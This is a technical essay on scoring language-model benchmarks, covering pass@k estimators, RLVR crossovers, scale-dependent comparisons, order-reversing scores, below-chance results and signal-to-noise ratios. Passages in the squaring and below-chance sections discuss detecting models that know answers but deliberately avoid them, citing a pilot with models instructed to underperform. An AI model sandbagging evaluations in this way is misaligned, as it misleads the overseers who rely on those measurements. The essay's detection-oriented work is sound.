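Each rule is strictly monotone in p, the success rate on a single task. The second rule computes 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ and the third computes p⁵. The second compresses the upper end of the scale, so success rates of 40% and 90% score almost the same, and both score well above a rate of zero. The third compresses the lower end, so a rate of 40% scores almost as low as zero.

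An evaluator can check whether such a reversal is possible by sorting each model's success rates from highest to lowest and comparing them position by position. If one model's rate is at least as high in every position, its average score is at least as high under every monotone rule. Here the sorted rates are 0.9 and 0 for A, and 0.4 and 0.4 for B. A is higher in the first position and B in the second, so the ranking can depend on the rule.

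The second and third rows are examples of pass@k and pass^k. For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass^k is the average of pᵏ. Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate both from stored attempts. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this underestimates pass@k. For a task with n attempts, c of them correct, the unbiased estimate is

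pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the stored ones are all failures. If a model's true success rate is 10%, its true pass@5 is 0.41. With ten stored attempts, the obvious method gives 0.35 on average and the unbiased one 0.41. The same reasoning gives C(c, k) / C(n, k) as the estimate of pass^k.

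*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure the reliability of agents that serve simulated customers. The best agents of the time, such as one built on GPT-4o, completed fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Newer agents can be inconsistent too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work with several stages. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312, so it solved 26 tasks at least once but only 15 every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that pass^k is still an average, so it can't show which tasks became more reliable. The paper proposes comparing repeated runs task by task with paired statistical tests.

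### Base models against trained models

The best-known reversal of this kind concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve ones it could already solve more often. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from base models and their RLVR-trained versions, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

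The trained models did better on the first attempt, and the base models tended to overtake them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Longer training widened the contrast for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that they trained on problems from the Omni-MATH collection:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
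|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, mostly because of very hard problems. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 70%, pass@1 rises 40 points on that problem, but pass@256 stays near 100%. If the rate on another problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 falls by less than one point, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on Minerva, where training left more problems with success rates near 100% and more at exactly zero.

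They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what RLVR can achieve. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. The RLVR-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the RLVR-trained model's answers, although that check covered only two problems. A model trained instead on a stronger model's written solutions scored higher than the base model at every k.

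Some of their own figures are more mixed than their summary, in which base models overtake trained models on every benchmark. After 150 steps, the trained model in the table is still ahead on MATH500 at k = 256. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on that measure, and three narrowly beat it on the Omni-MATH test. Many of these gaps are small, and one point on the Omni-MATH test is about eight of its 821 problems. Each curve is also noisiest at the largest k, because Yue and colleagues sampled only that many answers per problem, so a single correct answer decides whether a problem counts as solved.

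A success may also be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) responds with a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct. A language model checked the reasoning several times, and the trained 32B model kept high scores even when a solution had to pass every check. This automatic grading covers far more solutions than the manual check, but it may favour the style of trained models.

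*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tests whether the curves really cross, treating the whole curve as one statistical claim and comparing both models on the same problems. On 1,060 new competition problems, it confirmed a crossing for two 1.5B-parameter models, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, and found none for two 7B models. In controlled runs with up to 4,096 attempts per problem, a standard RLVR algorithm (GRPO) fell behind the base model from about 200 attempts, while supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. Training also had different effects on problems that had been equally hard for the base model. Success rates rose several times over on some of them, while on a minority the trained model settled on a wrong answer. RLVR therefore changes which problems are harder than others, so no single curve from old success rates to new ones can describe its effect.

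*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It models training as shifting probability between solution strategies that many problems share. If different problems need different strategies, making one strategy more likely makes another less likely, and the model gets worse at some problem. If it gets worse at the hardest problems, the curves must cross at some k. The 7B results are consistent with the proof, since the model may not get worse at the hardest problems, or the curves may cross only at a larger k than anyone sampled.

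*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support for Yue and colleagues' reading. It isolates 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B base model got wrong with greedy decoding and a trained version got right. The base model's pass@1 on them was 0.235, and with 64 attempts it solved all 29. But GSM8K is easy by current standards, and the paper also finds that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a larger gain from better formatting.

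The evidence suggests that RLVR often concentrates success on fewer problems, but it doesn't establish an upper limit. Pass@256 can reveal losses that don't show up in pass@1, though pass@1 is still the more relevant metric for a company that gives each customer a single answer.

### Comparing one gain with another

Evaluators also compare differences, for example when they claim that one model improved more than another or that progress is speeding up. The slope of the transformation doesn't cancel in these comparisons, because a gain δ₁ near m₁ becomes g′(m₁)δ₁ and a gain δ₂ near m₂ becomes g′(m₂)δ₂. A change of scale can therefore change which gain is larger.

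Suppose training raises one model's accuracy from 10% to 20% and another's from 50% to 65%. The second model gained more in percentage points (15 against 10), but the first gained more in log-odds (0.81 against 0.62) and doubled its accuracy.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in memory research. In its hypothetical experiment, people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the probability of a correct answer falls further in one condition than in the other. This doesn't establish that forgetting is faster in that condition, because the researcher wants to measure the quality of the stored information and assumes only that better information makes a correct answer more likely. Loftus drew several curves that satisfy this assumption. With some of them, forgetting is faster in the same condition, with another it is equally fast in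 both, and with another it is faster in the other condition.

Some comparisons hold under any strictly monotone rescaling of the scores. If model A beats model B on short tasks but loses to it on long ones, no such rescaling can remove the reversal, which Loftus calls a crossover interaction. The reversals between base and trained models are also crossover interactions, because the order of the averaged scores changes with k. For other comparisons, it helps to know the general shape of the curve from ability to accuracy. If the curve flattens towards the top, a gap between two models that widens as accuracy rises must also widen in ability, but a gap that narrows may do so only because the curve flattens.

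Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) returned to the problem 33 years later in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, with examples of wrong conclusions that Loftus's argument can prevent. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) extended Loftus's argument to main effects in *Buy three but get only two*. They argue that when an experiment has two factors at two levels each, the smallest of its three effects (one for each factor and one for their interaction) is always uninterpretable.

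Claims of acceleration based on a single series of scores are especially sensitive to the choice of scale. Suppose three successive models, released a year apart, reach accuracies of 2%, 8% and 24%. Progress is speeding up in percentage points, with gains of 6 and then 16, but slowing down in ratios, from a fourfold improvement to a threefold one. For any three rising scores, some strictly monotone scale makes the two gains equal. Scoring by exact match over many tokens, for example, can make a steady trend curve upwards. An evaluator who claims acceleration therefore has to defend the scale as well as the data. This is easier when the scale's units matter in their own right, such as the dollars a company pays for computing time or the hours of work an agent saves.

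## Check for scoring steps that reverse order

The predictions so far assume that a better raw output never gets a worse score. Some scoring steps violate this assumption, which can destroy evidence of a capability but can also reveal evidence that a simple cut-off would miss.

### Squaring a score

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for models without a capability and 1 for models with it. The AUC is then 0.76. Squaring every score lowers it to about 0.64. After squaring, a capable model's score X₁ exceeds an incapable model's score X₀ only if X₁ − X₀ and X₁ + X₀ have the same sign. The difference and the sum are independent here, and each is positive with probability 0.76, so the new AUC is 0.76² + 0.24². The AUC falls because squaring gives 2 and −2 the same value, although a score of 2 is 4.5 times as likely to come from a capable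 model and a score of −2 is 12 times as likely to come from an incapable one.

Squaring helps if the capability changes the spread of the scores but not their mean. Suppose both groups have a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for the incapable models and 2 for the capable ones. The AUC of the original scores is 0.50, because a capable model and an incapable one are equally likely to score higher. Squaring raises the AUC to 1 − (2/π) arctan(1/2), or about 0.70. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a cut-off on the original score catches 21% of the capable models, while a cut-off on the squared score catches 33%.

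Both results follow from the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score for telling the groups apart. When the means differ, the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), which rises with x, so squaring x scrambles the order. When only the spreads differ, it is ½e^(3x²/8), which rises with x², so squaring x puts the scores in the right order. If the capable models had both a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the best score would be the distance from −1/3. An evaluator could see such a case when all the models in a group know the answers to a test, but some give them and others avoid them.

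### When wrong options gain probability too

Reversals are common in multiple-choice tests that rank options by probability, because the correct option's share and the item score also depend on the wrong options. Here is one four-option question at two points in a model's training:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.10 | 0.40 |
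| Probability of the other two options together | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −1.61 | −1.20 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Item score | 1 | 0 |

The correct answer has become 50% more probable, but the item has gone from being scored correct to being scored incorrect. This can happen when a model learns what kind of answer a question calls for. Early in training, it gives most of its probability to replies that are not among the listed options. Later, the correct option and any plausible wrong ones all become more probable.

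A graded score can still reverse the order if it also depends on the wrong options. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the four shares and their ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. In this example, the score worsens from 0.34 to 0.65 if the two weaker options are equally probable.

In a 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a family's scores and the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting to plain probability did not change rank correlations. Dividing that probability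 by the total probability of the listed options cut the figure to 40%. It stayed at about 40% with the Brier score and fell further when answers were marked right or wrong. The scoring methods ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic tested.

Part of the last drop would occur with any right-or-wrong score. Suppose every model above some level of computing power answers a question correctly, and every model below it answers wrongly. The rank correlation between correctness and computing power is then √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of models that answer correctly. Even without any fluctuation, this exceeds 0.75 only if p is between 25% and 75%. The drop from 90% to 40% is stronger evidence for Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, because the correct option's share of the probability is still a graded score. They also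 found that correct and wrong options tend to gain probability together, but that the probability of the wrong options can vary by many orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

Later experiments show that the step can change a research conclusion. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and let them consult retrieved documents while answering. Smaller models gained more from the documents when scored by the probability of the correct answer, but larger models gained more when scored by the correct option's share or by accuracy. The documents seem to have raised the probability that small models gave the correct answer without raising it much relative to the other options. Someone deciding whether to add document search to a small model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending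 on the score used.

The probability of the correct answer can still be the better score for some purposes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes up to a billion parameters, and checked how often small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the more accurate large model. At most small sizes, the probability of the correct answer predicted this at least as well as any other score, and on five of ten benchmarks it did better than accuracy. On two programming benchmarks, using it instead of accuracy raised the rate of correct predictions from little better than chance to about 80%. For models close to the full size, accuracy and other scores that penalise probability on wrong options tended to predict better. Those scores had an advantage at that size because the researchers were trying to predict accuracy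 itself.

In *DataDecide*, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted how useful a dataset would be about as well as the probability of the correct option did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much text on the subject a model has seen. A rising probability for the correct answer can therefore reflect familiarity with the topic, which helps to predict a dataset's usefulness but doesn't show that the model can pick the right answer.

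Researchers still disagree about how predictable accuracy is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law if the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed. The two findings are compatible if much of the irregularity comes from comparing models with different training set-ups. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied individual questions, and a benchmark average can be smooth even when results on many of its questions flip back and forth. But they argue that shifts among the wrong options don't simply cancel in an average. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes benchmark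 accuracy as less predictable than the loss that models minimise during training.

### How dividing by length changes the answer

Suppose a model gives one option a total log-probability of −6 over three tokens and another a total of −7 over seven tokens. The first option has the higher total, but dividing by token count reverses the order, since the first averages −2 per token and the second −1.

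Dividing every total by the same number would preserve the order, but here each option is divided by its own length. The option with the lower total wins after division whenever the ratio of the lengths exceeds the ratio of the log-probabilities, and in this example those ratios are 7/3 and 7/6. The result also depends on the unit of length. If the three tokens are long words with 24 characters in all, and the seven tokens are fragments of a formula with 21 characters, the log-probabilities per character are −0.25 and −0.33, and the three-token option wins again.

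Neither rule is right for every test, because the total favours short options and the average favours options with predictable endings. Adding three nearly certain tokens to the three-token option, each with a log-probability of −0.01, raises its average from −2 to about −1, even though the added tokens are not evidence that the option is correct. The problem largely disappears when the model answers with a letter, since every option then has the same length.

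Tokens also make models harder to compare, because different models split the same text differently. If two models both assign an answer a total log-probability of −6, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into six, their per-token averages are −2 and −1. Dividing by characters avoids this. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides by characters to select a model's answer, and by bytes to calculate its loss on the correct one. Magnusson and colleagues found that dividing by characters worked best for most of their tasks, although the trends were similar under other rules. Reversals on individual questions therefore need not change a comparison between datasets, but an evaluator who has stored the log-probabilities and option lengths can check this by re-scoring under each rule, without rerunning the models.

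### Scores below chance

Suppose a model answers 3 of 20 two-option questions correctly. A model that guesses would get three or fewer right about once in 780 tests. The usual correction for chance gives a score of (0.15 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.7. If the evaluator then replaces negative scores with zero, the model gets the same score as one that answered 10 correctly. Using the absolute distance from chance, here 35 percentage points, preserves the size of the deviation but gives 3 and 17 correct answers the same score. Keeping the negative score preserves both size and direction.

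The case for clipping assumes that people either know an answer or guess. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuitions about training neural networks, assumes that a model knows the answer to a share a of the questions and guesses on the rest. With k options, its accuracy is a + (1 − a)/k. Solving for a gives the correction for chance. A share can't be negative, so an estimate slightly below zero is probably bad luck. But −0.7 on 20 questions is far too low to be bad luck, so the model didn't simply know or guess.

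Clipping negative scores to zero also inflates averages. On a test with 20 two-option questions, a guesser's corrected score averages zero. Clipping raises that average to 0.088 because negative scores no longer offset positive ones. An evaluator who clips the score on each of many such tests before averaging them would credit pure guessing with almost 9% of the available score.

Neuropsychologists have used below-chance scores for decades in symptom validity testing, where a clinician gives two-option questions to someone who claims memory or sensory loss. A person with a real impairment should guess and score near 50%. Someone who scores far lower must have recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. In *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, Tsuji (2023) asked a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability to pick the more valuable of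 two sets of coins. He picked the wrong set more than ten times in a row, and the chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row is about 0.1%.

Such a test needs more questions when each question has more options. To make the chance of guessing every answer wrong less than 1 in 1,000, a test needs at least 10 questions with two options each, 25 with four, or 66 with ten. Multiple-choice benchmarks with many options therefore limit lucky guesses but make avoidance harder to detect.

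A score near chance doesn't prove ignorance, either. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that below-chance scoring catches 40% to 60% of people who feign an impairment and correctly clears about 95% of people who don't. Many of the feigners it misses mix right and wrong answers on purpose. In the paper's own experiment, 73 students who feigned colour blindness used this strategy. Under standard conditions, the number of correct answers separated them from simulated guessers with an AUC of only 0.53. Counting how often they switched between right and wrong answers, which the total score discards, gave an AUC of 0.69, because people who try to look random switch too often.

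Clinicians also use easy tests on which even impaired people do well. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, which has 50 two-option questions and on which a score of about 45 or lower is suspicious. A guesser would score 25 on average, so this cutoff relies on knowing how genuine patients perform, as well as on chance. Evaluators could do the same with tasks that much weaker models solve reliably. Evidence from language models is limited so far. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, found no significant below-chance results in a small pilot with models instructed to underperform.

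Even in medicine, a low score alone doesn't establish malingering. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* calls a score significantly below chance the "sine qua non" indicator of malingering. But the diagnostic criteria in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* also require a substantial external incentive and the exclusion of psychiatric, neurological and developmental explanations. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, add faulty equipment and mistakes by the examiner or listener to the possible explanations.

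Steffens and colleagues' statistical rule needs a correction before evaluators adopt it. It uses the probability of getting exactly the observed number of answers right, but it should use the probability of getting that number or fewer. On short tests the two often lead to the same decision. With 100 two-option questions, however, the probability of guessing exactly 45 correctly is 4.8%, so their 5% rule would flag that result, although guessers get 45 or fewer right 18% of the time.

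An evaluator who finds 3 correct answers out of 20 has several ordinary explanations to rule out:

- The labels may be inverted. A model that really got 17 right would then appear to have 3. Other capable models would also fall below chance, and the best of them would get the lowest scores.
- The wrong options may be attractive. If the questions are about popular misconceptions, a model that has learned those misconceptions will choose the wrong answer consistently. It should give the same wrong answers when the evaluator removes the options and asks openly.
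- The model may favour a position. If it always picks the first option, and that option is correct in only 3 of the 20 questions, it gets 3 right without knowing anything. Counting its choices by position shows this at once.
- The answers may be missing. A model that refuses 14 questions and guesses on 6 will get about 3 right, if the scoring program marks refusals as wrong.

The figure of 0.0013 applies only to a model that gives a valid answer to every question and guesses independently of the key. A small probability rules out that kind of guessing, but the evaluator has to read the outputs to find out what happened instead.

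### Questions that stronger models get wrong

The same faults can affect a few questions in an otherwise sound test without lowering the total score enough to raise suspicion. Evaluators can find them by checking each question's item response curve, which shows the probability that a model gives the answer marked correct at each level of ability. The curve normally rises with ability. If the answer key is wrong, it falls, because weak models sometimes guess the keyed answer while strong models choose the correct one.

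Scores can also fall and then rise as ability increases. Suppose a four-option question has a wrong option that misleads models with a partial grasp of the topic. A weak model guesses and is right 25% of the time. A middling model is misled in 60% of attempts, guesses in 30% and solves the problem in 10%, so it is right 17.5% of the time. A strong model solves the problem in 90% of attempts and is misled in the rest. An evaluator who tested only the weak and middling models would conclude that ability makes performance worse.

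Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, describe such curves with a mathematical model in which the same recorded answer can have several unobserved reasons, and the mix of reasons changes with ability. They prove that a curve can dip only if there are at least two ways of being right, such as guessing and solving, and can peak only if there are at least two ways of being wrong. An ambiguous question can produce a peak if weak models miss the intended answer out of ignorance, middling models find it, and strong models notice a complication and choose something else. Lee and Jo propose requiring a rising curve for the test as a whole while allowing exceptions for single questions. A dip is therefore a reason for an evaluator to inspect a question, but not necessarily to remove it.

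Item analysis looks for these questions in a table of which models got which questions right. The simplest method compares models' results on each question with their scores on the rest of the test. Suppose four of the five strongest models and one of the five weakest answer a question correctly. The correlation between being in the stronger group and being right is 0.6. If none of the strongest and two of the weakest are right, the correlation is −0.5, and the answer key is worth checking.

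Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compare every question with every other one. They measure how well a monotone curve predicts the results on one question from those on another, attach a minus sign if the two tend to move in opposite directions, and average over all the pairs. Questions with the lowest averages go to a human reviewer first. The table gives each method's AUC for ranking faulty questions as more suspicious than sound ones:

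| Method | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone curves between pairs | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary correlation between pairs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with the rest of the test | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The new method clearly beats the correlation with the rest of the test on only one of the three benchmarks, so an evaluator loses little by starting with ordinary correlations. The figures may also overstate how well all three methods work, because Hardy and colleagues took their lists of faulty questions from earlier reviews. Some of those reviews used statistical flags to find the questions, and those flags may pick out the same patterns as the three methods.

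A single correlation can miss a dip in accuracy between weak and strong models. The trap question above correlates positively with ability overall because the strong models do so well on it. Plotting the share of correct answers separately for weak, middling and strong models would show the dip, if there are enough models in each group.

A question can agree poorly with the rest of a test without being faulty. Hardy and colleagues warn that their method can flag too many questions if a test measures several abilities. For example, a single chemistry question in a mathematics test may look faulty because it measures something else. In tests of dangerous capabilities, stronger models may refuse more often, and a scoring rule that counts refusals as failures would then make the most relevant questions look faulty. Deleting questions based on their statistics alone could remove the best evidence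 of the capability.

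## Measure signal and noise on the benchmark itself

Predictions about signal and noise depend on assumptions, such as normal distributions and independent questions. An evaluator who can run a benchmark more than once can replace many of these assumptions with measurements:

1. Name the comparison that the score has to support, such as one training recipe against another.
2. Name the source of noise that could produce the same difference by accident.
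3. Collect repeated scores in which only that source varies.
4. Divide the signal by the standard deviation of the noise, separately for each candidate score.
5. Check that the score with the higher ratio also leads to better decisions.

### Choosing the comparison and the noise

Suppose a company wants to choose between two recipes for training data. It trains several models on each recipe, varying only the random seed within a recipe, and scores their answers to a four-option multiple-choice test in two ways.

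| | Accuracy | Correct option's share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, recipe A | 41.2% | 0.303 |
| Mean, recipe B | 42.8% | 0.308 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.67 points | 0.0016 |
| Difference / standard deviation | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Mean of recipe A / standard deviation | 61 | 189 |

The fourth row is a d-prime with variation between seeds as the noise. If the company later trains only one model per recipe, it will pick the better recipe with probability 95% (Φ(2.4/√2)) using accuracy and 99% using the graded score. That is a small improvement, but the last row, which uses another formula that researchers also call a signal-to-noise ratio, makes the graded score look three times as good.

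The right standard deviation to use depends on the claim being tested. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard error from the choice of questions was about 1.4 points. The larger figure matters for a claim about school science in general, but it overstates the noise in a comparison of two recipes on the same 1,165 questions, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores.

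A scoring program can add noise of its own. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) scores translations from sign language by having a language model write questions about a reference translation and then answer them from the system's translation. Across ten repeats of the whole process, a system's score on a German benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, while the choice of test sentences gave a standard error of about 1.3 points. Rewriting the questions many times would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the scores only a little, and adding test sentences would reduce it much more.

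### The mean divided by the standard deviation

To measure seed noise, Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that set the initial weights. They saved 21 checkpoints of each model over 210 billion tokens of training and tested them on 13 benchmarks. On nine of these, they compared the usual thresholded score with a graded one. On multiple-choice tests, the graded score was a probability. On GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it was the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer, a loss that falls as the model improves.

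Madaan and colleagues defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean score of the ten final models divided by the standard deviation of their scores. Graded scores had the higher ratio on all nine benchmarks, by factors of about 2 to 18. They concluded that graded scores may be better for comparing models.

The ratio doesn't support that conclusion because it uses the mean score, which doesn't measure the difference between two models. Adding 50 points to every model's score would raise the ratio without making the models easier to tell apart. Guessing also produces a high ratio on a long test. Ten models that guessed independently on MMLU's 14,042 four-option questions would average 25% with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Their ratio would be 68, higher than the trained models' 52. A model that gave every option a probability of exactly 0.25 would always get a graded score of 0.25,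 so its standard deviation would be zero and its ratio infinite.

When the score is a loss, the ratio can fall as models improve. The ten models had an average loss of 0.219 on HumanEval and a ratio of 124. If further training halved the average loss and left the standard deviation unchanged, the ratio would drop to 62.

Madaan and colleagues also measured how steadily each score improved during training, using the Kendall rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of its checkpoints. A value of 1 means that every checkpoint beats all earlier ones. Graded scores usually did better on this measure. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the graded score reached 0.90 and the thresholded one 0.56. On GSM8K, however, exact match (the thresholded score) reached 0.74 and the loss (the graded score) only 0.30. If there are no ties, the later of two checkpoints scores better 87% of the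 time with exact match and 65% with the loss. Yet the loss had the higher signal-to-noise ratio, 15 against 8. The thresholded score also did better on AGIEval, a collection of human exams, by 0.37 to 0.29, although the models were barely above chance on it.

### Subtracting chance

For multiple-choice tests, we can correct the signal-to-noise ratio by subtracting the chance level from the mean, so that the signal is how far the trained models score above random guessing. On ARC Challenge, the mean accuracy was 39.71% and the published ratio was 45.89, so the standard deviation was 0.865 points. With a chance level of 25%, the corrected ratio is 14.71 / 0.865 = 17.

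The last two columns below come from repeating this calculation on the paper's figures. Madaan and colleagues did not publish them.

| Benchmark | Published, accuracy | Published, graded | Corrected, accuracy | Corrected, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU, completion format | 303 | 678 | 101 | 50 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| PIQA | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |
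| SIQA | 92 | 387 | 26 | 34 |
| ARC Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| COPA | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |

The graded score now leads on three rows and trails on four. Its published advantage came mostly from the chance level, which makes up nearly all of the graded mean. On PIQA, for example, the models chose the correct option out of two 77% of the time, but their mean graded score was 0.517.

The correction assumes that a guesser's graded score would be one divided by the number of options. This holds if the score is the correct option's share of the probability on the listed options. The paper doesn't define the score this way, but mean scores such as 0.251 on a four-option test and 0.517 on a two-option test suggest this definition. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the score uses the correct answer or the predicted one.

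A standard deviation estimated from ten models is only rough. If two scores had the same true ratio and independent noise, their estimated ratios would still differ by more than a factor of two about 5% of the time. In the corrected columns, only the difference on COPA is much larger than a factor of two. The table therefore removes the evidence for a large general advantage of graded scores, but it is not evidence that accuracy is the better score.

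The correction is also very sensitive to the chance level when models score close to it. Madaan and colleagues list a chance level of 20% for AGIEval, which gives corrected ratios of 3.7 for accuracy and 30 for the graded score. If half the questions had four options and half had five, the chance level would be 22.5%, and the ratios would be only 1.0 and 1.9.

Changing the question format had a much larger effect than changing the score. In the usual format of MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the completion format, the prompt leaves out the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option as a continuation. The ten models scored 25.9% in the first format and 37.5% in the second, and the Kendall correlation with training time rose from 0.09 to 0.95. The corrected ratio for accuracy rose from 1.7 to 101.

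Some models do better with lettered options than with completions. Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with completions, and a 13B model that Madaan and colleagues trained for longer also eventually did better with letters. Across 70 models, however, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92. Madaan and colleagues recommend the completion format for comparing training choices early on, when a model may know an answer but not yet be able to pick its letter.

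### Recent papers still use different definitions

Some researchers still divide the mean score by the standard deviation. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to choose Portuguese benchmarks, but calculates it over the training checkpoints of a single model, so any improvement during training counts as noise. A model that scores 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% at five checkpoints has a ratio of 3.2, while a model that stays within half a point of 25% has a ratio of at least 45.

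The benchmarks that Corrêa and colleagues call the Hard Set show the problem. Their scores have rank correlations above 0.8 with training time, so they track progress well, but their signal-to-noise ratios are all below 10. Corrêa and colleagues kept these benchmarks because they also considered the correlations. They subtract the chance-level score when they combine several benchmarks, but not when they calculate the ratio.

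A good translation score should give similar results for sentences that mean the same thing and a much lower result for unrelated sentences. To measure this gap, Ranum and colleagues scored groups of human translations of the same sentence and subtracted the score for translations of other sentences. BLEU-4, the standard score in the field, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference. Its gap between matching and unrelated sentences was 16.5 points, and its scores within a group had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so the ratio was 2.1. The question-answering score had a ratio of 12.5. On a second collection of translations, the ratios were 3.1 for BLEU-4 and 23.0 for the question-answering score.

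This floor is a measurement rather than a theoretical guessing rate, so the method also works for scores with no obvious chance level. However, the ratio measures how well a score detects the same meaning in different words, so an evaluator comparing two translation systems still has to measure the difference between them.

### The spread between models

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's mean score. It defines noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's mean score.

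If 25 models score between 30% and 36% with a mean of 33%, the signal is 6/33. If a typical model's checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the noise is 0.5/33 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12. Adding 50 points to every model's score shrinks the signal and noise by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 12.

Even a group of equally good models would get a ratio above zero, because noise separates the best score from the worst. The expected gap is 3.9 standard deviations for 25 draws from one normal distribution and 2.8 for eight draws. Evaluators should therefore compare ratios only between groups of the same size, and treat a ratio of 3 or 4 as little evidence of any signal.

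The researchers chose checkpoint noise because it takes little compute to measure. To test whether it could substitute for other sources of noise, they trained twenty models with about a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different orders of the training data. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. Benchmarks with more of one kind of noise therefore tend to have more of the others, but the correlation doesn't show that the three kinds are equally large. An evaluator comparing two separately trained models should still measure the noise from initial weights and data order if possible.

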